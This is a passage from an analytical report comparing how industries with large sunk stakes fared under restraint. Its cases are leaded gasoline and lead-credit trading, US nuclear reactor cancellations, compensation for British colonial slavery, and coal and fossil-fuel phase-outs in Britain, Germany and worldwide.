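Ethyl and other companies sued the EPA over its rule restricting lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict an additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health, and the companies argued that this required proof of actual harm. Scientists still disagreed about how much harm the lead in exhaust did, and in December 1974 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set the rule aside, two to one. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the full court reversed that decision, five to four, holding that a significant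 risk of harm was enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that June.

Refiners had more success in winning delays after that. The EPA set an interim limit of 0.8 grams for January 1978, then suspended it for refiners who were making a good-faith effort to install equipment, a group that owned more than 75 percent of the country's refining capacity. Fears of a gasoline shortage in 1979 led to another year's delay. The half-gram limit took effect in October 1980, 21 months later than originally planned. That was a small gain for four firms that had strong reasons to organize and had resisted for seven years. The court case accounts for some of the delay, but the agency was also worried about fuel supplies, a concern unrelated to the additive makers' profits.

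### The attempt to relax the rule

In 1981 the Reagan administration's Task Force on Regulatory Relief, under Vice President George H. W. Bush, put the lead limits on its list of rules to reconsider. Small refiners had the most to gain because they had less reforming equipment than the large companies, and some were still allowed up to 2.65 grams of lead per gallon under waivers that were due to expire. Early in 1982 the EPA proposed to give them more time.

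The proposal came as the health evidence was getting stronger. A national survey found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood had dropped by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, which closely matched the decline of lead in gasoline. Refiners who had already paid for new equipment also had little reason to support relief for competitors who hadn't. In October 1982 the EPA tightened the rule instead, ending most of the special treatment for small refiners.

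The new rule also closed a large loophole by setting a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon for leaded gasoline alone. The old half-gram limit was an average over leaded and unleaded gasoline together, so every extra gallon of unleaded let a refiner put more lead in the rest. Du Pont expected Americans to buy about 107 billion gallons of gasoline in 1981, including 48 billion leaded, so the old limit would allow about 1.1 grams in each leaded gallon (0.5 × 107 ÷ 48). By 1990 Du Pont expected 15 billion leaded gallons out of 92 billion, which would allow just over 3 grams, more than the average before the phase-down began.

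### The 1985 cut and the trade in lead credits

In March 1985 the EPA ordered a much deeper cut, from 1.1 grams to 0.5 in July and to 0.1 in January 1986. Its analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), estimated that in 1986 the cut would add about $608 million to refining costs and bring about $7.8 billion in benefits, both in 1983 dollars.

About $5.9 billion of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adult men, which meant fewer heart attacks and strokes. The evidence for that link was new, and the EPA said its decision did not rely on it. But without those benefits the total was still $1.9 billion, about three times the cost. The EPA valued the benefits for children, such as lower medical bills and less remedial schooling, at $600 million. Leaded fuel also corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, so drivers would save about $900 million on maintenance,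 which was more than the refining cost.

The makers' remaining stake looks small beside these sums. Forecasters in the early 1980s expected American demand for the additive to be about 260 million pounds in 1985. Even at a dollar a pound, that was $260 million in annual sales, less than half of the 1977 figure, and PPG had already left the business. Refiners now had more money at risk than the makers did, and the agency had found a way to reduce it.

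From late 1982, the EPA let refiners trade lead credits. A refiner that used less lead than the limit allowed earned credits for the difference and could sell them to one that used more. Suppose two refiners, Cedar and Elm, each make 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline a year with 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, and the limit drops to 0.5 grams. Each has to remove 60 million grams a year. Cedar has modern equipment and can do it for 1 cent a gram, while Elm would pay 4 cents. With trading, Cedar cuts its lead to 0.1 grams per gallon, earns 40 million credits, and sells them to Elm for 2 cents each. Elm then has to remove only 20 million grams.

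| | Cedar | Elm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without trading | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | $3.0 million |
| Cost of removing lead, with trading | $1.0 million | $0.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Credits sold or bought | −$0.8 million | +$0.8 million | 0 |
| Final cost with trading | $0.2 million | $1.6 million | $1.8 million |

The two refiners use 100 million grams of lead in total, the same as they would have without trading, but they spend 40 percent less to comply. Elm also gets more time to modernize because Cedar uses less lead than it could have. But people who live where drivers buy Elm's gasoline breathe more lead for a while.

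In 1985 the EPA added banking, which let refiners that cut lead early keep the credits for use through the end of 1987. The agency expected this to save the industry more than $200 million. Banking made the steep cut of 1986 easier for refiners like Elm without weakening the limit on total lead. The small refiners, who had fought hardest in 1982, needed it most.

### What the makers did next

The additive makers kept raising prices as the market shrank. Tetramethyl lead, a related additive that refiners often blended with tetraethyl lead, sold for about 43 cents a pound when federal price controls ended in early 1974. By May 1978 it sold for about 76 cents, an increase of more than three-quarters, while consumer prices rose by about a third. Of the 24 increases in additive prices from 1974 to 1979, 20 followed announced increases in the price of lead. But the Federal Trade Commission found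 that Ethyl, Du Pont and Nalco were also making more profit on each pound, at least through 1977.

American demand fell from over a billion pounds in 1974 to about 400 million in 1980. A billion pounds at 43 cents a pound would bring in $430 million, and 400 million pounds at 73 cents would bring in about $290 million. By that rough measure, the industry's sales revenue fell by only about a third while its volume fell by some 60 percent.

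Meanwhile the companies let their plants run down. PPG stopped approving money for modernization around 1973, except for pollution controls. Du Pont closed one unit in 1975 instead of spending $750,000 to meet environmental rules, and Ethyl shut its Houston additive plant in 1980. Little could be sold afterwards, because the additive was so toxic that companies had to cut up the tank cars that had carried it. But a closed plant did not keep losing much money, since about 80 percent of the cost of making the additive was raw materials and other expenses that ended when production stopped.

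Ethyl Corporation put its profits into other businesses. Petroleum chemicals fell from 62 percent of its sales in 1965 to 36 percent in 1972, mostly because it bought companies that made paper, plastic containers and aluminum products. It also bought a firm that made instruments for measuring pollution in car exhaust. The new businesses earned much less, so diversification protected shareholders more slowly than it changed the sales mix. Ethyl also warned that losing lead additives would raise the cost of its other chemicals, which shared plants and raw materials with them.

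Exports were the other outlet. Ethyl opened a plant in Greece in 1967 to supply Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and by the end of that year it had seven distribution terminals in Latin America and the Caribbean. In early 1973 it told shareholders that growing sales abroad would soften the effect of the American rules. Exports did not fully make up for the loss, because for much of the 1970s Ethyl, Du Pont and PPG charged less abroad than at home. But most poorer countries had no limits on lead and fewer refineries that could do without it.

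The largest foreign producer, Associated Octel, belonged to five oil companies, including Shell and BP, and it outlasted the American makers. In 2010 its successor, Innospec, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia so they would keep buying the additive. According to the UN Environment Programme, Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for cars, in July 2021. The American cut had taken full effect 35 years earlier.

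## Early nuclear power: large sunk investment that did not protect the industry

The makers of lead additives were defending old plants that had long since earned back their cost. American electric utilities in the 1970s, by contrast, had billions of dollars invested in nuclear reactors that had yet to produce any electricity. Even this unrecovered investment did not protect the industry. Utilities canceled 100 reactors between 1972 and 1982 and ordered no new ones after 1978. In 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) called nuclear power an option that no utility would seriously consider.

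### What the industry had at stake

A nuclear plant costs more to build than a coal plant but less to fuel. In the early 1950s, utilities had little interest in nuclear power because coal and hydroelectric dams served them well. The federal government offered money and research support to companies willing to build demonstration reactors. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, utilities also feared that Washington would build reactors itself, as it had built power plants through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility.

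The size of this federal support is hard to determine. RMI (1985), an energy research group critical of nuclear power, claimed that subsidies had exceeded $75 billion in 1983 dollars. That figure covers subsidies in general, not research spending alone. Taxpayers had already spent the money, and no company would lose it if construction stopped.

The reactor makers General Electric and Westinghouse took losses to get the market started. *Nuclear Follies*, a Forbes cover story (Cook, 1985), reports that they sold 21 plants at fixed prices in the 1950s and 1960s and cites an estimate that cost overruns reached as much as $800 million. The plants ran well enough to persuade utilities that nuclear power would be cheap, and many orders followed. For the next generation of plants, suppliers switched to contracts that paid their costs plus a fixed fee. Utilities then paid for any overruns, so most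 of the money at risk was theirs.

OTA's *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad* (1984) counted 59 utilities that owned nuclear plants, 4 reactor makers, 12 engineering firms and about 400 qualified component suppliers, some of them Canadian. The industry employed about 90,000 people, half of whom operated and maintained existing reactors, so a halt to new orders did not directly threaten their jobs.

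The best-documented sum is what utilities spent on reactors they never finished. *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the US Energy Information Administration, put it at about $10 billion for the 100 reactors canceled by the end of 1982. Nearly all of this, $9.46 billion in mid-1982 dollars, went into 42 of the reactors.

The total investment in all nuclear plants, finished and unfinished, is much less certain. Writers usually quote a figure of $125 billion by early 1985, which they credit to Forbes. Energy Information Administration figures allow a rough check. The agency calculated that the $10 billion was nearly 7 percent of what utilities had spent on building power plants since 1972, which implies about $145 billion for plants of all kinds. Utilities financed about $28 billion of new plant in 1982, according to OTA's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984),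 and two more years at that pace would bring the total to about $200 billion by the end of 1984. For the $125 billion figure to be right, roughly 60 percent of that total must have gone into nuclear plants. That is possible, since nuclear plants cost 30 to 100 percent more to build than coal plants, but it seems safer to say that utilities had invested on the order of $100 billion.

### Orders, cancellations and abandoned plants

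The Energy Information Administration counted a cancellation whenever a utility ordered a reactor and later decided not to complete it.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Reactors canceled |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 |
| 1972–1974 | 107 | 14 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |
| Total | 251 | 100 |

Builders had started work on only 18 of these 100 reactors, and utilities had never applied for construction permits for 29 of them.

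Other tallies differ mainly in what they count and when they stop. Cook reported 75 cancellations since 1978, while the table's source has 62 from 1978 through 1982. The other 13 would have to fall in 1983 and 1984. Ten of them are named either in Patel's *THE BIG PICTURE* (2018) or in *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*, a list from the federal safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Patel counts more than 100 cancellations among about 230 projects. Her project total is lower than 251 because she starts from projects that safety regulators reviewed. Removing the 29 paper orders from 251 leaves 222, which is close to hers. She also writes that construction had begun on nearly half of the canceled reactors, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts, even allowing for later cancellations.

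The plants that utilities abandoned after 1982 were much closer to completion, and far more expensive. Patel gives these figures in the dollars of the time:

| Project | Year abandoned | Share complete | Approximate amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble Hill 1 and 2, Indiana | 1984 | 56% and 33% | $2.5 billion |
| Zimmer, Ohio | 1984 | 97% | $1.6 billion |
| Midland 1 and 2, Michigan | 1986 | 85% | $4 billion |
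| Shoreham, New York | 1989 | 100% | $6 billion |

Zimmer shows why sunk money did so little to save a nuclear plant. Its owners had spent $1.6 billion and expected to need another $1.5 billion and two more years to finish it. The $1.6 billion was gone whatever they did, so they had to decide whether the 810,000-kilowatt plant was worth about $1,850 more per kilowatt. They decided to convert it to burn coal instead.

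The same reasoning favors keeping a plant open once it is running, because the owner needs only to cover the cost of fuel and operation. By the end of 1988 the NRC had licensed 110 nuclear plants, which supplied about 20 percent of the country's electricity, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Shoreham was an exception, where politics played a larger part.

### Why utilities canceled

The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons for the 100 cancellations through 1982 from the utilities and from state regulators' written decisions. Most cancellations had more than one reason.

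| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Other power sources became cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused to certify the plant | 6 |

Cook points out that utilities had a reason not to admit to bad management, since regulators might then refuse to let them recover the cost of a canceled reactor from customers. Even so, no utility cited changing regulation as the only reason for a cancellation.

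Growth in electricity use fell from 7.1 percent a year between 1960 and 1972 to 2.6 percent a year between 1973 and 1982. A utility that needed 10,000 megawatts of capacity and expected the old growth rate would plan for about 19,900 megawatts ten years later. At the new rate it would need only 12,900, so 70 percent of the planned expansion would be unnecessary. Despite the cancellations, the industry's spare capacity rose from about 21 percent of peak demand in 1973 to 33 percent in 1982.

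Slower growth in demand should have hurt coal as well, but utilities canceled only 39 coal, oil and gas units between 1972 and 1982, with about a fifth of the capacity of the canceled reactors. They still planned to complete 43,000 megawatts of coal plants between 1988 and 1991, against 11,000 megawatts of nuclear. OTA attributes the difference mostly to construction costs. After inflation, nuclear plants due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled. Coal plants also took 40 to 50 percent less time to build.

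Long construction times became very expensive as interest rates rose. The yield on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7 percent in 1965 to 13.4 percent in 1980. Most states did not let a utility charge customers for a plant until it was running, so the utility added the cost of financing to the value of the unfinished plant on its books. At 12 percent a year, a four-year delay would increase a $2 billion investment to $3.1 billion, even with no further construction.

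Selling shares to pay for a new plant made existing shareholders a little poorer when the shares traded below the value of the utility's assets. In 1981 the average utility's shares traded at about 70 percent of that value. Suppose a utility has 100 million shares backed by $20 of assets each, and regulators let it earn 12 percent on those assets, or $2.40 a share. If the shares trade at $14, the utility must sell 10 million of them to raise $140 million. It then earns 12 percent on $2.14 billion, divided among 110 million shares, or $2.33 a share.

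People disagreed most about why construction had become so expensive. Industry executives blamed the NRC, which issued hundreds of new safety rules between 1978 and 1983. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. Cook mainly blamed bad management by utilities, contractors and regulators. His best evidence is that costs varied between plants under the same federal rules, from $932 per kilowatt at Duke Power's McGuire 2 in North Carolina to $5,192 at Shoreham. Florida Power & Light built St. Lucie 2 in six years for $1,795 per kilowatt, despite a hurricane and the new rules.

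Differences in management may explain why Shoreham cost more than five times as much as McGuire 2, but they explain less about why the new plants on Cook's list cost three to four times as much on average as those already running. Rules, inflation and interest rates affected every project, well managed or not. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) also mentions shortages of materials and skilled workers. Komanoff (1985), an energy consultant, argued that the industry and the government had repeatedly ignored actual plant costs in their forecasts. He thought the waste on reactors still unfinished after 1982 might reach $100 billion. If he was right, many of these plants were bad investments from the start, and realistic forecasts would have stopped them much earlier.

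### How much of this was restraint

The nuclear industry was already declining before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which is often blamed for the decline. New reactor orders dropped from 28 in 1974 to 4 in 1975, and by the end of 1978 utilities had canceled 52 reactors, 38 of them in the previous four years. The accident happened on March 28, 1979, when a stuck valve and mistakes by poorly trained operators damaged a reactor.

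This timing rules out the accident as the cause of the decline, but not regulation. Federal safety requirements had been growing since the early 1970s, and a 1971 court decision forced the government to study the environmental effects of each proposed plant and the alternatives to it. These rules lengthened construction and raised costs before 1979. Three Mile Island probably mattered more for reactors already under construction. All 18 cancellations of such reactors came between 1980 and 1982, although interest rates were also very high in those years.

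Some government actions directly restrained the industry. After the accident, the NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for ten months. California had already barred new nuclear sites in 1976, pending a solution for radioactive waste and a state study of underground construction. The law led one utility to cancel two reactors and contributed to the cancellation of two others. Authorities in other states refused to certify six more. States thus directly blocked, or helped to block, ten of the 100 canceled plants. Some of these states cited low demand for electricity, so this count may overstate the role of opposition to nuclear power.

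The Shoreham nuclear plant is the clearest case of political opposition stopping a project despite a large sunk investment. The Long Island Lighting Company finished the reactor in 1984, but since the Three Mile Island accident the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had required an approved plan for evacuating the area around each plant. Suffolk County decided that a safe evacuation was impossible, and the state rejected the company's plan. The plant never sold any power, and a public authority later bought it for one dollar and dismantled it.

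Most other projects ended because utilities no longer expected to need them or could not pay for them. Safety rules and public opposition made those problems worse, but nobody can say by how much, because new rules, higher interest and poor management could all add to the cost of the same delayed plant. The American nuclear program is therefore a weaker precedent for deliberate restraint than the phase-outs of CFCs and leaded gasoline.

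### Who paid for the abandoned plants

State commissions set the prices most utilities could charge, so when a utility canceled a reactor, its commission decided how much of the loss customers would pay. Commissions usually let the utility recover its spending from customers over about ten years, but without earning a return on the balance not yet recovered. For example, a utility that lost $100 million would collect $10 million a year for ten years. If its investors could earn 12 percent elsewhere, those payments would have a present value of only $56.5 million. The utility could also deduct the loss from its taxable income immediately, which passed part of the cost to taxpayers.

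The Energy Information Administration estimated how the cost of a typical canceled plant would be divided. These are its middle estimates, with rounding:

| Years of customer payments | Investors | Customers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 10 | 28% | 30% | 43% |
| 20 | 38% | 6% | 56% |

Six reactors owned by public utilities accounted for $4.2 billion of the money spent on canceled plants. These utilities had no shareholders to share the loss, so their customers would normally have to repay it. The exception was the Washington Public Power Supply System, which defaulted on $2.2 billion of bonds after abandoning two reactors and left the bondholders with the loss.

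That leaves about $5.3 billion for the larger cancellations by investor-owned utilities. If commissions had treated them all in the usual way, with payments spread over ten years, investors would have lost about $1.5 billion, less than a sixth of the $9.46 billion. Actual treatment ranged from full recovery in New York to none in Oregon and Wyoming.

Spreading the loss made it easier for utilities to abandon plants. The Energy Information Administration concluded that the tax deduction encouraged them to cancel plants at a later stage of construction than they otherwise would have. By contrast, Cook writes that utilities in Ohio, Oregon and Missouri could not legally recover the cost of unused plants, so once a project was a third or half complete, they kept building in the hope of finishing it and charging customers. This did not always work, as the Zimmer plant in Ohio illustrates.

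Some customers resisted paying for reactors, although they had little say in these decisions and Olson's theory would predict that they would stay quiet. A finished reactor could raise bills suddenly. Union Electric in Missouri needed an increase of at least 42 percent to pay for its Callaway plant. Large industrial customers had enough at stake to act on their own, and at Midland some of them refused to accept higher rates. Commissions also became less generous, so a utility could no longer be sure of recovering its money by finishing a plant. In 1984 Pennsylvania refused to let a utility charge for $287 million of the cost of a completed reactor because the state already had enough capacity.

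Officials did worry about the utilities, as Lindblom would have expected. New York's commission raised rates to keep the Long Island Lighting Company out of bankruptcy. Michigan had $108 million of pension money in bonds issued by Consumers Power, the owner of the Midland nuclear plant. But officials could rescue a utility without rescuing its reactor, because the company could still sell electricity from other plants, including coal plants that could substitute for nuclear power.

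The reactor makers had no such substitute within their nuclear business, and the industry's capacity to supply new reactors fell by about two-thirds. But they could still sell fuel and services to existing plants, and the new safety rules created extra work. According to OTA, modifying operating plants might require 3,000 to 6,000 technical workers. Contractors building new plants were also paid for changes, so they had little reason to fight the rules. Utility workers fared worse. Time's *Pulling the Nuclear Plug* reported that after canceling Marble Hill, Public Service of Indiana planned to cut 100 jobs and put 573 of its remaining 4,000 workers on a four-day week.

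### Why France kept building

France expanded its nuclear program after the 1973 oil crisis. By early 1985 it had built 30 reactors and had 27 more under way, according to Cook. The state-owned utility, Électricité de France, used two standard sizes of reactor. The government approved the designs and controlled what the utility paid for equipment, and the public could not intervene in licensing once a project was under way. The newest reactors cost about $1,000 per kilowatt, less than most new American ones.

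The comparison somewhat overstates the French advantage. The American costs include interest during construction, which was a third of the cost of McGuire 2, but the French figure excludes it. The best American plants cost about as much as the French ones. France also differed from the United States in several ways, so its success does not show which difference mattered most.

State ownership alone did not guarantee that reactors would be finished. The Tennessee Valley Authority belonged to the federal government and had no trouble raising money, yet it canceled 8 of its 17 reactors, mainly because it had overestimated demand. France was building reactors partly to replace imported oil, which gave it a reason to continue even if demand grew slowly. The Nixon administration had a similar goal in 1974, when it counted on nuclear power for 40 percent of American electricity by 1990. But it could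 not order utilities to build the reactors or state commissions to make customers pay for them.

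## Two larger stakes: British colonial slavery and fossil fuels

CFCs and lead additives were small industries compared with the American economy, and utilities gave up most of their canceled reactors for commercial reasons. Nobody could tell from these three cases alone whether restraint worked because little was at stake or for some other reason.

British colonial slavery and fossil fuels were both far larger stakes. They can test the claim that a large enough stake makes restraint impossible, though two cases cannot establish a rule.

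Slavery was a crime against the people it held captive. This report includes it in a comparison of economic stakes only because its defenders held wealth on a national scale and used that wealth to resist abolition. The sums below are prices that slaveholders and officials put on human beings, and they do not include what the enslaved people lost.

### What the slaveholders had

In 1833 British law still treated more than 800,000 people in the colonies as property, most of them in the Caribbean, where the main crop was sugar. University College London's *Legacies of British Slave-ownership database* records some 8,000 estates. In a submission to the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, the college said that 46,000 slave-owners received compensation. Our History's *British Slave-ownership database* (2013) mentions only 3,000 families, perhaps because it leaves out owners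 who lived in the colonies.

Many of the 46,000 were not rich. The BBC guide *How did slave owners shape Britain?* quotes a widow who depended on her late husband's estate and was "much in want of money." Olson would expect so many scattered owners to have trouble organizing. But the big planters and the London merchants who sold their sugar had a standing committee. They funded it with a levy on sugar arriving in port, so a merchant could not easily leave the cost to others.

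The commissioners who later divided the compensation valued the enslaved people at about £45 million. That was close to a year of British government spending, and it did not include the land, the sugar mills or the merchants' ships.

Slaveholders also sat in Parliament. Dozens of the 658 members of the House of Commons owned plantations, lent money to planters or traded in sugar. Historians' counts vary with how close a connection to slavery they require. One member, John Stewart, had inherited sugar plantations from his slave-owning father and spoke in defense of slavery several times.

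Such a group could delay a bill or bargain over its terms, but could not defeat it without allies. The Reform Act of 1832 weakened the group by abolishing many of the tiny constituencies where a rich man could in effect buy a seat. In the election that followed, abolitionists pressed candidates to promise publicly to vote for emancipation.

Resistance by enslaved people also made slavery harder to defend. Tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and the colonial authorities executed more than 300 people after putting down the revolt. Many politicians in London concluded that slavery would lead to more revolts and require more troops.

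### Whether the sugar economy was already declining

If slavery was dying anyway, the £45 million greatly overstates what Parliament gave up. The historian Eric Williams made the best-known case that it was in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the British sugar islands never recovered from American independence, which cut them off from their cheapest supplies of food and timber. Their soil was wearing out, and foreign colonies produced sugar for less. British consumers paid extra because import duties protected colonial sugar, and manufacturers who wanted free trade came to see the planters as a burden. In his account, Parliament abolished slavery once it was no longer useful to British capitalism.

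Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade figures show the opposite for the years before 1807, when Parliament banned the slave trade. The Caribbean colonies had a larger share of British overseas trade at the start of the nineteenth century than before the American Revolution. Britain had also just acquired fertile new sugar land in Trinidad and on the South American coast. He concluded that the decline came later and that Parliament helped cause it by cutting off the supply of captives from Africa.

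Drescher's evidence is strong for 1807 but less informative about 1833, when sugar prices had fallen and many planters were deep in debt. The compensation rates give some idea of the stake by then, because the commissioners based them on what buyers had paid for enslaved people in each colony during the 1820s. The rate was about £21 a person in Barbados, an old sugar island, and about £31 in Mauritius, where sugar was expanding. Buyers in both places evidently still expected years of profit, though more in the newer colony. The stake had probably shrunk in the older islands, but it was far from worthless when Parliament acted.

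### What Parliament paid

The government first planned to lend the slaveholders £15 million and keep the people they had enslaved working for them as "apprentices" for twelve years. The slaveholders' side got the loan changed into a gift of £20 million. Abolitionists got the apprenticeship shortened to six years for field workers and four for everyone else. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act on August 28, 1833. It took effect the following August but did not apply everywhere. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* lists India as one of the exceptions.

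The page Our History puts the £20 million at 40 percent of the government's annual spending but gives no source. The share is about right, since the government was spending roughly £50 million a year. According to *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022), Britain had never added so much to its national debt outside wartime. A group of financiers led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore lent £15 million, and the government paid the other £5 million in its own bonds.

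As with the Civil War figures, the sum's value in modern money depends on the method of conversion. Anson and Bennett adjust for consumer prices and get about £2 billion in 2022. Our History gives £16.5 billion, more than eight times as much, presumably because it also accounts for growth in wages or the economy.

The largest share of the bond payments, about £3.4 million, went to claimants in Mauritius, the Cape of Good Hope and the Virgin Islands. Anson and Bennett traced this money through more than 13,500 transactions in the Bank of England's ledgers and found that ten account names handled £2.2 million of it. The largest accounts belonged to partners in London banks and merchant firms, who collected the money for distant owners and charged a commission. By 1844 the recipients had sold almost all the bonds. Compensation gave owners cash to invest elsewhere in place of property that nobody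 could legally sell after abolition.

Apprenticeship compensated the owners a second time, through the unpaid labor of the people who had been freed. They had to keep working for their former masters, and special magistrates could have them flogged if they refused. The law limited the unpaid work of field laborers to 45 hours a week. After protests in the colonies and a new campaign in Britain, apprenticeship ended for everyone in the Caribbean in August 1838, two years earlier than planned for field laborers.

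These terms make it possible to estimate the owners' exposed stake. The £20 million covered about 44 percent of the £45 million valuation. If the price of an enslaved person reflected a steady profit that the owner expected to last forever, discounted at 10 percent a year, the first four years of profit would make up about 32 percent of the price. Apprentices worked shorter hours than enslaved people had, so the owners probably got less, perhaps 24 percent. Together, the money and the unpaid labor would have returned about two-thirds of the official value.

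The owners also kept their land, and the duties protecting colonial sugar stayed in place until 1846. The people who had been enslaved received no money.

### What depends on fossil fuels

Fossil fuels are a much larger business, and the stake is spread across nearly every country. The most complete figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises a group of mostly rich, energy-importing countries.

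| Measure | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Annual investment, expected for 2026 | Oil, gas and coal | $1.2 trillion |
| Annual revenue, average from 2018 to 2023 | Oil and gas | about $3.5 trillion |
| Market value, 2023 | Private oil and gas companies | $6 trillion |
| Employment, 2023 | Oil and gas | nearly 12 million workers |

The investment figure comes from the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026). Just over $1 trillion of it pays for producing, processing and transporting the fuels: slightly less than $500 billion for oil, $330 billion for gas and $180 billion for coal. Most of the rest probably goes to power plants, since gas-fired plants alone account for nearly $120 billion.

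This spending changes slowly. In early 2026 a war in the Middle East effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed. Yet companies barely changed their plans for the year, because earlier decisions had committed about three-quarters of all energy investment.

According to the IEA, governments received about half of the oil and gas revenue, or some $1.75 trillion a year. Many governments also own oil companies, and the IEA's *The Oil and Gas Industry in Net Zero Transitions* (2023) attributes more than half of world output to these national companies. The seven Western companies known as the majors, including ExxonMobil and Shell, produce less than 13 percent.

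Lindblom assumed that officials and business owners were different people, and that officials held back because they feared what owners might do. In a country with a national oil company, the government itself would lose the profits. A treaty to limit oil production would need the consent of states that depend on the proceeds.

The customers' stake is harder to measure because it includes every car, furnace and power plant that burns fuel. Many customers could end up better off. Under the IEA's path to net-zero emissions by 2050, the average household's energy bill would fall by about 5 percent by 2035, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). But someone has to buy the electric cars and heat pumps first, and annual investment in electrification would have to rise to around $800 billion, nearly three times its recent level.

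### What climate policy would destroy

Climate policy would erase only part of the $6 trillion market value of private oil and gas companies, because they could keep selling some fuel for decades. According to the IEA's *Oil and gas industry faces moment of truth*, their value would fall by a quarter, or $1.5 trillion, if governments met all their energy and climate goals, and could fall by as much as 60 percent, or $3.6 trillion, if the world limited warming to 1.5°C.

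Semieniuk and colleagues published a peer-reviewed estimate in *Nature Climate Change* that covers both state-owned and private production. They put the lost profits from oil and gas fields at more than $1 trillion, then traced the losses through a global network of shareholdings to find who would ultimately bear them.

The method traces losses from each field to its ultimate owners. If a field in Brazil loses $100 million of its value and a listed company owns 40 percent of the field, the company loses $40 million. If a Dutch pension fund owns a tenth of the company, the fund's members lose $4 million. Across all the fields, this calculation places most of the market risk on private investors, overwhelmingly in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It shifts more than 15 percent of the worldwide risk from fields outside these countries to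 investors in them.

Governments that want to limit oil production abroad may therefore risk their own citizens' savings. Most savers own too few oil shares to organize over them, but officials may still worry about a sudden fall in the value of pension funds.

Neither estimate includes coal mines, and Semieniuk and colleagues' figure also leaves out refineries, power plants and the equipment that customers own. Climate change also threatens homes, farms and other assets whose owners would gain from limits on fossil fuels. The political scientists Colgan, Green and Hale describe climate politics as a conflict between these owners and the owners of fossil fuel assets.

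### Coal power in Britain and Germany

The clearest limits on fossil fuels so far apply to coal-fired electricity. In 2012 coal generated about two-fifths of Britain's power. From 2013 the government charged power plants an extra tax on their carbon emissions, which made coal more expensive to burn than gas. In 2015 it announced it would close all coal plants by 2025, and the last one, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, shut on September 30, 2024.

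The government did not compensate the owners of the coal plants for closing them. Most of the plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so their owners had recovered the cost long before, and several of these companies also generated power from gas or wind. Few miners were left to object, since the last deep coal mine closed in 2015. By 2018 coal supplied only about 5 percent of British electricity. The deadline mainly prevented the remaining plants from reopening or running longer if gas became expensive.

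Germany had more to lose, because it still mined large amounts of lignite, a soft brown coal burned in power plants next to the mines. A 2020 law ends coal-fired power by 2038 at the latest. The government agreed to pay the two main lignite operators €4.35 billion, of which €2.6 billion is for RWE in the west and up to €1.75 billion is for LEAG in the east. EU rules restrict government aid to companies, so the European Commission had to approve both payments. It approved RWE's in December 2023 and LEAG's in November 2025, according to Enerdata's *EU Commission approves €1.75bn German plan to close lignite-fire power plants* (2025).

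The money for LEAG covers lost profits and the fixed costs of closing early, including support for employees who have to find other work, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. Nordot's *EU green-lights German government compensation for coal phase-out* reports that about €1.2 billion is for repairing the damage left by mining, while the remaining €550 million depends on conditions.

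Lost profits are hard to establish in a case like this. Power companies in the EU have to buy permits for their carbon emissions, and if the permits become expensive enough, a lignite plant may lose money well before its legal closing date. Its owner then loses nothing from the ban, and Germany could be paying for a closure that the permit price would have caused anyway.

The government had a legal reason to be generous. An earlier law had ordered nuclear plants to close, and the Federal Constitutional Court found it partly unconstitutional because it did not compensate the owners adequately. In March 2021, ten years after that law, Germany agreed to pay them €2.4 billion. An article from the legal publisher Lexxion argues that the Commission gave this experience too little weight when it began examining the lignite payments. If Germany risked losing in court again, part of the €4.35 billion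 was paid to avoid a lawsuit.

Coal regions received much more than the companies. In 2020 the federal government promised them up to €40 billion by 2038 for railways, research institutes and other projects meant to replace mining jobs. The timetable differs between regions. RWE agreed to stop in 2030, eight years early, while LEAG's plants will close in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038, as Clean Energy Wire reports. Many politicians in the east oppose a faster exit because the region has fewer other employers.

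### Fossil fuels outside these limits

These closures have not stopped the world's coal industry from growing. The IEA expects investment in coal supply in 2026 to be the highest since 2012. China accounts for almost 70 percent of that investment and for nearly all approvals of new coal-fired power plants. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz may strengthen this trend in parts of Asia, where some governments want to keep old coal plants running so they depend less on imported gas. The strait's closure has also increased sales of solar panels and electric cars, so in the longer term it could either raise or lower coal use.

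Limits on oil and gas production are weaker still. Britain plans to stop issuing licenses to explore for new fields in the North Sea, though it will support further extraction near existing platforms. Norway has issued 57 new production licenses and offered another 76 areas for exploration.

Worldwide investment in oil is falling for the third year in a row. The causes the IEA lists include companies' caution about spending, more efficient drilling and a shortage of equipment, but not climate policy. Orders for new gas-fired power plants reached a 25-year high in 2025, partly because American data centers need electricity.

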